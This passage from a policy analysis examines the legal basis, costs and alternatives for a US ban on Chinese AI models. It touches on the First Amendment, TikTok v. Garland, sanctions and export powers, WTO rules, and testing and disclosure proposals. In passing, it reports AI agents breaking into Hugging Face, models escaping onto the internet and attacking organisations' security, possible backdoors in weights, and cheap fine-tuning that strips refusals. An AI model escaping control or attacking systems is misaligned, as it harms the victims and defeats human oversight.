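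Users may have the best argument, because theirs does not require a court to decide that weights are speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech. Courts could likewise protect weights as something people need to get information and write. Rozenshtein similarly concedes that the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its machine code. He thinks this rarely matters for weights, because most people can use a hosted model instead. That reply is weaker if an origin ban also covers the hosted service.

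In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. The safeguards the Ninth Circuit listed in *Bernstein* would be a sensible starting point: officials must decide within a short, fixed time, applicants must get prompt court review, and the government must prove its case. A rule that required Commerce Department approval before anyone posted a fine-tuned Qwen would need at least these safeguards.

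### TikTok and the reason for a ban

Even if weights are protected as speech, the government may restrict them for good enough reasons. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech based on its content, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

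In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a 2024 act that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It considered the act content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, and because TikTok couldn't escape the ban by changing which videos it showed.

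The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not decide whether this reason concerned content, because it found that Congress would have passed the act for data protection alone. It called its holding narrow and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

Judges disagree about the manipulation argument. The D.C. Circuit (2024), which heard the case first, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the act on both grounds. Justice Gorsuch rejected the manipulation argument, writing that "[o]ne man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" but he voted to uphold the act on the data ground.

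A ban on DeepSeek's app could rely on much of the same reasoning about data, because the questions people send it may be at least as private as their taste in videos. Congress would still need evidence about how much data DeepSeek collects and why milder measures would not work.

A copy of Moonshot's Kimi running on an American server doesn't send Moonshot any data, so protecting data cannot justify banning it. The 2024 act let TikTok continue operating if a sale ended its working relationship with ByteDance. Someone who runs a downloaded model has arguably achieved the same separation, since the developer can't change that copy or see how anyone uses it.

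The government could answer that the developer's training and any backdoor remain in the model's weights. That reason would be content-neutral. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted predictions about what China might do without proof that it had done so, but the predictions had to be reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and the Court relied only on the public record. No published test has shown that anyone planted a backdoor in a leading Chinese model. A ban that also covered an isolated copy used to count stock would probably look broader than necessary.

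A model's censorship is a weaker justification for banning private use. A law that mentions only nationality can still be content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says. If Congress banned Qwen because it repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The government's best reply is that it objects to a foreign adversary's control, not to any opinion. That reply fits TikTok better than open-weight models, because ByteDance could change TikTok's recommendations every day, whereas a downloaded model stays the same and anyone can test it.

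Banning only the models that fail a propaganda test would seem fairer than banning every Chinese model, but it would more clearly regulate content, since a developer could escape the ban by changing its model's answers. The government has more freedom to use such a test for its own purchases, because a customer may decide what it wants a product to do.

State governments would face an additional problem because foreign policy belongs to the national government. In 2023 a federal judge blocked Montana's statewide ban on TikTok partly for that reason and partly on free-speech grounds. States can still keep DeepSeek off their own devices.

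### Which powers could stop a free download?

A ban also needs a legal basis. Congress could pass a new law, but the president and federal agencies have to rely on existing powers, most of which fit physical goods or payments better than a file that can be downloaded for free.

| Power | What it mainly covers | Could it stop a private free download? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement law | Purchases, agency systems and contract work | No |
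| The 2024 TikTok act | Large apps under a foreign adversary's control | Probably only the app, not the weights |
| Emergency powers act of 1977 | Dealings that involve a foreign interest | Perhaps, unless weights are "informational materials" |
| Executive Order 13873 | Technology from foreign adversaries | More plausibly, but with the same exemption problem |
| Entity List | Exports to listed organisations | No |
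| International Trade Commission orders | Imports that infringe intellectual property | Probably not, if the file arrives electronically |

The 2024 act names ByteDance and TikTok, so it could cover ByteDance's Doubao chatbot if the company offered the app to Americans. The president can add other companies if they are controlled by a foreign adversary, pose a significant threat and have more than a million monthly users. But the act describes apps through which people generate, share and view content, and DeepSeek could argue that its users talk to a model and not to one another.

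The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main law behind American financial sanctions, lets the president restrict many dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest after declaring a national emergency. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a House bill that would have officials consider using the act against companies that improperly copy American models. Sanctions could stop an American company from paying Moonshot for a licence or a hosted service. A free download involves no payment, but the Treasury could argue that the developer's copyright gives it an interest in every copy.

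The Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from the president's powers under this act. In 2020 federal courts blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok because the restrictions exceeded his authority under the act. The exemption covers any format and lists CD-ROMs, which, like AI models, require a machine to use. But the other listed items are things like films, photographs and artworks, and a court might see a model as a tool instead.

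Open weights may fit the exemption better than a chatbot's answers do. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under sanctions rules the exemption applies to material that already exists. Posted weights exist before anyone downloads them, while a chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks.

Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order behind the ban on Kaspersky's sales, is the closest legal authority for a ban on private use. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit companies from acquiring, installing or using risky technology from foreign adversaries. The department could therefore order cloud companies and download sites to stop offering a Chinese model. In Kaspersky's case, the department also banned updates but did not penalise people who kept using software they already had. The order is based on the 1977 act, so anyone challenging a ban on weights could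 invoke the exemption for informational materials too.

The Entity List is part of US export-control law, so it does not cover an American's download of a Chinese model, which is an import. Hugging Face, for example, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, although Zhipu was on the list. The list could apply if an American engineer sent Zhipu unpublished technical data, for example by pasting it into the company's hosted chatbot, because that could count as an export.

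Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls using export controls against imports "puzzling". It recommends that American companies take complaints about copied models to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not digital files sent over the internet. The commission could therefore stop a hard drive containing Kimi's weights at the border, but probably couldn't stop someone from downloading them.

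### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tested the limits of its export powers by telling Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards.

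The order depended on the user's nationality, not the model's origin, but it raised the question of whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A foreign user receives answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January the House had also passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers export law much more clearly applicable to the weights themselves.

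An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. If the government's broad reading of "export" prevailed, it would help the government control who uses American models, but it would not give the government power over Chinese models that Americans download.

### Trade law

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country that has opened a sector to foreign competition must generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, and it must treat suppliers from different member countries alike. The United States has made commitments on computer services, so a ban that applied only to Chinese hosted models would probably conflict with these duties. It is less clear whether a free download counts as trade in services. Government purchases are largely exempt, and China has not joined the organisation's separate agreement on them.

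The services agreement also has a security exception, which lets a country take action that it "considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in situations such as war or an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel disagreed and examined whether an emergency existed.

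China could complain to the WTO, but it would have little chance of a binding ruling. Since December 2019, its appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. China could more easily respond with restrictions of its own.

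## What would an origin ban cost, and what could be used instead?

Nobody knows exactly what a ban on Chinese models would cost American companies, because they don't have to report which models they run. The available figures suggest the cost would be small for many companies but large for those that run cheap open-weight models at high volume. A ban would be hard to enforce against people who already have the model files. Other rules could address some of the same risks at a lower cost, but no single rule addresses all of the risks.

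### How much American companies use Chinese models

Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to a House investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how much American businesses use these models, because people worldwide download from such sites, automated systems often fetch the same file many times, and a single download can serve millions of customers or none.

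Figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, measure use more directly. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine busiest models were Chinese. They processed 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. But OpenRouter also has customers worldwide, and its totals exclude use by companies that buy directly from a developer or run a model on their own servers.

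Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to automated work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average request in October used 86,200 tokens when it came from an AI agent and about 3,500 when it came from a person, so a few heavily used agents can use more tokens than thousands of people. Open-weight models processed more than 70 percent of the tokens in November, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

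Nearly half of the start-up founders who replied to a survey said they used open-weight models in their products. The investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited the survey in a letter of 22 July, according to the Atlantic Council. Founders in an investor's network are not typical of American businesses, and the figure includes open-weight models from every country.

### The House inquiry

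The best evidence about individual companies comes from a joint inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. It began on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. The committees told Airbnb that they were examining how Chinese laboratories copied American models by distillation and then released the results as open weights (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). On 31 July they also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. The chairmen acknowledged in that letter that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

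Bot Mutiny, citing the committees' findings, reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A ban would therefore cost Airbnb money without taking any direct revenue from Alibaba.

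DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. Its threshold for that label was $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so all 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while most other uses could switch to other models almost immediately.

The committees' November report makes 12 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, agencies and their contractors could use Chinese models for government work only under limited waivers. The report also recommends keeping the models out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. That rule could bind private companies such as electricity suppliers, so it would go further than most existing bans.

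### What switching would cost

OpenRouter's totals give a rough idea of the price gap. If closed models take 74 percent of spending for 22 to 27 percent of the tokens, an average token from a closed model costs eight to ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Part of that gap comes from differences in the work. Open-weight models now do much of the work of agents, which mostly re-read text that the provider has already stored, and stored text is much cheaper to process.

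Suppose a start-up spends $20,000 a month on a Chinese model and $100,000 on everything else. If it had to pay eight times as much per token, its monthly costs would rise from $120,000 to $260,000. For a supermarket chain with the same AI bill, the increase would be a tiny share of total costs.

These prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing. If they later raise their prices, a ban would cost less than today's price gap suggests. The average price per token on OpenRouter also fell 84 percent between early January and late November, partly because customers moved to cheap open-weight models, a shift that a ban would partly reverse.

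The start-up could avoid most of the increase by switching to an American open-weight model. Google, Nvidia and Thinking Machines make them, but the best one ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) likewise describes most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

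A model's ranking matters most to companies with the hardest tasks. A model in tenth place may summarise a support call well, so Airbnb could probably switch more easily than a company selling a coding agent. Companies that can afford a closed American model might get a better product. According to Hedlin, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. But a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines can't do that with most closed models, even if it can afford them.

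### Enforcing a ban on files that anyone can copy

A ban could change which models most companies use, even though no government can recall the copies of Qwen and Kimi that people have already downloaded. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models because of those copies, in a CNBC report that Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* reproduces. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work at chokepoints. A domestic ban can too, if officials act where many users depend on a few companies.

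The Commerce Department could enforce a ban at download sites, for example by ordering Hugging Face to remove Chinese models and any derivatives whose pages name a Chinese base model. Users could still download the models from a site abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or copy the files from a colleague.

Cloud companies matter more, because the largest models need expensive hardware. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published by Just Security, would focus on cloud hosts, coding platforms and sellers of business software. A cloud company can easily remove Kimi from the models it offers, but it would find it much harder to stop a customer from loading Kimi onto a rented server unless it inspected customers' files.

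Officials could also restrict Kimi K3 through Moonshot's licence. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. If the government prohibited such agreements, these companies could not lawfully offer K3, even without a rule about the weights themselves.

The CNAS plan cites two precedents for how to write the ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the products of one named company, Kaspersky. In January 2025 it acted more broadly on internet-connected cars, restricting certain technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A ban that names companies is easier for officials to check, but unlike one based on jurisdiction, it has to be updated when a new developer appears.

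Companies that run the weights themselves would be the hardest to police, because they send no payments or traffic to China. The House committees learned about Airbnb's and DoorDash's models from the companies' own documents and briefings. A regulator would need similar powers to obtain information, or would have to rely on employees to report violations. Large companies would mostly comply, since their lawyers would not want to risk a penalty, but hobbyists and small firms could keep using the models with little chance of getting caught.

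The ban would become more effective over time, because old copies of K3 would still work but would fall behind newer models that American clouds could not offer. Companies would also need time to replace the models they already use. DoorDash estimates that its hardest case would take six months, twice the 90 days that section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would give contractors after new guidance.

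### The case for a rule of origin

Supporters of origin rules rely heavily on the argument that a Chinese developer whose service passes every test may later be legally compelled to obey a secret government order. According to the CNAS plan, the Commerce Department reasoned this way about Kaspersky. It considered the company's software an unacceptable risk, however well it performed, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services.

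This is a strong argument against a hosted service, whose operator can change the model or hand over data after any test. It is weaker against downloaded weights, because a later order from Beijing cannot change a file on an American server. But an order could have come before the release, and tests cannot rule out a backdoor, so a buyer has to decide whether to trust the model's maker.

A list of companies is also easy to apply, because a purchasing officer can check a supplier's name in a minute without sending the model to a laboratory. But only technical tests can identify derivatives whose base model is undeclared, so the list saves no effort in those cases.

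Supporters also consider dependence on Chinese models dangerous in itself. CNAS (2026), in an earlier report, argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen also point to new licences, such as K3's, that require some large users to negotiate terms.

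China could also cut off the supply of its open-weight models. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance open releases against security and control. China's draft export rules could keep the weights of the largest new models in the country.

DoorDash's answers suggest that this dependence is still fairly mild, since the company could move most of its uses almost immediately. Companies also keep the weights they already have. A more serious problem could arise if American developers stop making open-weight models because they cannot match Chinese prices, leaving no good substitute when someone needs one. A ban would give those developers more customers, but those customers would pay higher prices.

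### The case against

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, argues that treating Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as safe would be "a smokescreen for protectionism". American models have also caused security incidents, which an origin ban would not have prevented. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic later reported that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations.

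An origin ban might also have made the response harder. Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only after a closed American model's safeguards misclassified its requests as hacking and blocked them. These examples are good evidence that an origin ban is not enough, but they don't show that it is useless, because a government can worry about both accidents at home and sabotage from abroad.

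Opponents also object that a ban would catch harmless derivatives. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban is even harder to defend in the case of CTGT's student model, which learned finance from DeepSeek's hints without acquiring its censorship. Section 1651 would still exclude that model from defence work if officials decided that DeepSeek's contribution was "material".

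The most political objection is that a ban would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks accuses the leading closed laboratories of seeking such protection and, according to Axios, describes them as "already a duopoly" by revenue. Y Combinator and its co-signatories warned that denying start-ups these models would "function as a tax on intelligence" while foreign rivals kept full access. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies wrote that open-weight models strengthen competition. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

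These companies have their own interests. Start-ups want cheap models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. The closed laboratories are also less united than Sacks suggests. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google later joined the companies urging officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, although OpenAI's head of strategic futures had warned of "full AI communism". Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but supports safety testing for all sufficiently capable models and measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states.

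### Punishing conduct

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government punish specific conduct, such as using fraudulent accounts, stealing trade secrets or getting advanced chips illegally. A Chinese developer that did none of these things could then offer its models without restriction.

Violations of a rule on conduct are hard to prove. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies distilling any model, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that, given the timing, distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. A conduct rule also wouldn't address a backdoor in a model trained without breaking any American law.

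### Testing every model

The Just Security article proposes requiring every model, foreign or American, to pass safety tests both before and after it enters the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The article mentions several possible testers, including auditors approved by CAISI and an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. China already makes foreign and domestic developers pass its content tests, so the article calls it reasonable to ask Chinese companies to pass a safety test in the United States.

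This approach could exclude a dangerous American model that an origin ban wouldn't cover. But the proposed tests don't cover censorship, and they can't reliably find backdoors. The article also proposes withdrawing a model from the market if later tests reveal a flaw. That works for a hosted service, but an open-weight model that failed the tests would be as hard to remove as a banned one.

Testers would also have to decide whether to examine an open-weight model as its developer released it or as an attacker could alter it. The House committees cite a test in which about $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. If testers assume attackers will do this, any open-weight model with dangerous abilities will fail, including an American one. If they test only the released version, a developer can pass with safeguards that attackers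 will soon remove.

The administration already has a framework for reviewing advanced models but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Developers therefore can't tell from public information whether it treats Chinese and American models alike.

### Testing first, then restricting

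The CNAS plan also begins with testing but would use the results to restrict Chinese models. CAISI would evaluate models soon after release and publish its findings, which would cost $60 million a year by the plan's estimate. Publication could stall even with that funding. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

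The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would then write voluntary standards for trustworthy models. Buyers could put the standards into contracts, which is how an earlier guide on protecting sensitive information became binding on defence contractors. Finally, the Commerce Department would use the test results to decide which Chinese models to restrict and for which uses. According to the plan, published evidence would make restrictions more convincing to allies and more likely to be upheld in court.

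The plan overstates what tests can do when it lists backdoors as something testers can measure, since no test can rule them out. It also predicts that no Chinese model "would come close" to meeting the standards. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5 in a comparison by Deniz and colleagues, and publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. Both models might still fail the standards on censorship.

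An American model that failed the same standards could lose customers, but the final step would restrict only foreign technology. The plan is therefore an origin rule combined with a test, which makes it narrower than a ban on every Chinese model and would give developers some reason to make their models safer.

### Rules on hosting, ownership and lineage

A hosting rule would require companies to keep sensitive data on servers in the United States or another approved country. It would address the most direct risk of using a Chinese service, and Airbnb's Qwen models already run in the United States. But location isn't enough by itself, because Moonshot could rent a server in Virginia and still receive an order from the Chinese authorities.

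An ownership rule would prevent this by excluding services whose operators are controlled by a Chinese company, wherever their servers are. An American host could still offer the same weights. Officials would have to check contracts as well as shareholdings, because K3's licence could give a large American host obligations to Moonshot that its customers never see. If the rule also applied to the owner of the model's original developer, it would become an origin ban.

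Neither rule would remove censorship or a backdoor from the weights. The government could partly address this by making hosts test the models they offer. Microsoft's documentation says that models the company doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer.

One alternative to a ban is to require disclosure of a model's lineage, as section 1652 of the Senate's bill would for defence contractors. Under a wider requirement, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and could have decided whether they minded. If researchers later found a flaw in Kimi, those customers would also know that they might be affected.

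A buyer can use a label that names the base model to run its own tests, so the CNAS plan goes too far in calling labels "meaningless" without public evaluations. But many small buyers would not know what to do with that name. Disclosure also depends on suppliers knowing the model's lineage and reporting it honestly.

### Labelling propaganda

Section 1650 of the Senate's bill would regulate the sources behind an AI model's answers, regardless of where the model came from. According to the text on Bill Sponsor, anyone supplying AI to the Defense Department would have to attach "clearly cited sources" to its outputs, label any "foreign adversary propaganda source" as such, and name the country. The requirement would cover text and images, including summaries and translations. It could therefore catch Chinese state media that an American model repeats.

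The section explicitly allows vendors to train on material from any source. Intelligence analysts often need to know what Chinese state media are reporting, and a label would let them read that coverage without mistaking it for independent news.

The mechanism would work best when a model looks up documents before it answers. If the analyst asks about a collision in the South China Sea, for example, the system might find one article from Reuters and another from Xinhua, China's state news agency. It could then cite both and flag the second as Chinese propaganda.

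If the model answers from what it learned in training, there is usually no document to cite, because its wording may draw on thousands of texts and there is no record of which ones influenced it. A vendor could search for similar text afterwards, but finding the same sentence in Xinhua would not prove that the model learned it there. A label also can't help with omissions, such as an answer that leaves out the Tiananmen Square massacre, because missing text has no source to label.

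The definition of propaganda is also broad enough to include any website that the government of a covered nation owns or partly funds, so rainfall figures from China's weather service would get the same label as an editorial about Taiwan. If analysts saw the label on too many harmless facts, they might start to ignore it.

The department's chief AI officer would have 180 days to write the standards, including one for how much of an answer must come from such a source before the answer needs a label. Those standards could make the rule more workable, for example by requiring citations only for documents the system retrieved.

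### Building American substitutes

Some proposals would reduce the use of Chinese models by giving companies better alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which generally means legal protection for developers who meet certain conditions. Building substitutes is the most direct answer to dependence, and it would lower the cost of any later ban. It would take time and probably public money, and companies might still prefer Chinese models if they stayed cheaper. A capable American open-weight model would also be available to attackers in every country, which is why Hedlin wants the government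 to support safer open-weight models as well as stronger ones.

### Five cases under each rule

The table applies each rule separately to the same five products, assuming that the rule covers the buyer and that no other restriction applies. The origin ban uses section 1651's definition of a derivative. The student model is American and was trained using a Chinese teacher model, but has none of the teacher's censorship.

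| Rule | Chinese hosted service | Unaltered Chinese weights on US servers | US fine-tune of Chinese weights | US student without the censorship | US model with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin ban | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned if the teacher's part is "material" | Allowed |
| Safety tests for all models | Allowed if it passes | Allowed if they pass | Allowed if it passes | Allowed if it passes | Banned if it fails |
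| CNAS plan | Restricted if tests justify it | Restricted if tests justify it | Unclear; depends on how the rule treats derivatives | Probably allowed | May lose customers, but no ban |
| Hosting in the US | Banned if data leaves the US | Allowed | Allowed if hosted in the US | Allowed if hosted in the US | Allowed if hosted in the US |
| Ownership of the operator | Banned | Allowed if the host is American | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
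| Disclosure of lineage | Allowed, with its origin declared | Allowed, with their origin declared | Allowed, with its base declared | Allowed; teacher declared if the rule covers distillation | Allowed |
| Section 1650 | Allowed, with sources labelled | Allowed, with sources labelled | Allowed, with sources labelled | Allowed, with sources labelled | Allowed, with sources labelled |

The student model is the clearest case of an origin ban banning too much, because it has no Chinese weights and none of the behaviour that worries officials. Requiring safety tests would base the decision on how the model behaves. It is also the only rule in the table that could keep the weak American model off the market.

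The unaltered Chinese weights are harder to judge. The hosting and ownership rules allow them because no data goes to China, and a safety-testing rule would allow them if they passed. Only the origin ban would exclude a copy with a backdoor that every tester had missed. That protection matters a lot on a network that controls weapons and very little in an app that estimates food delivery times, but a general ban would keep both from using the model.
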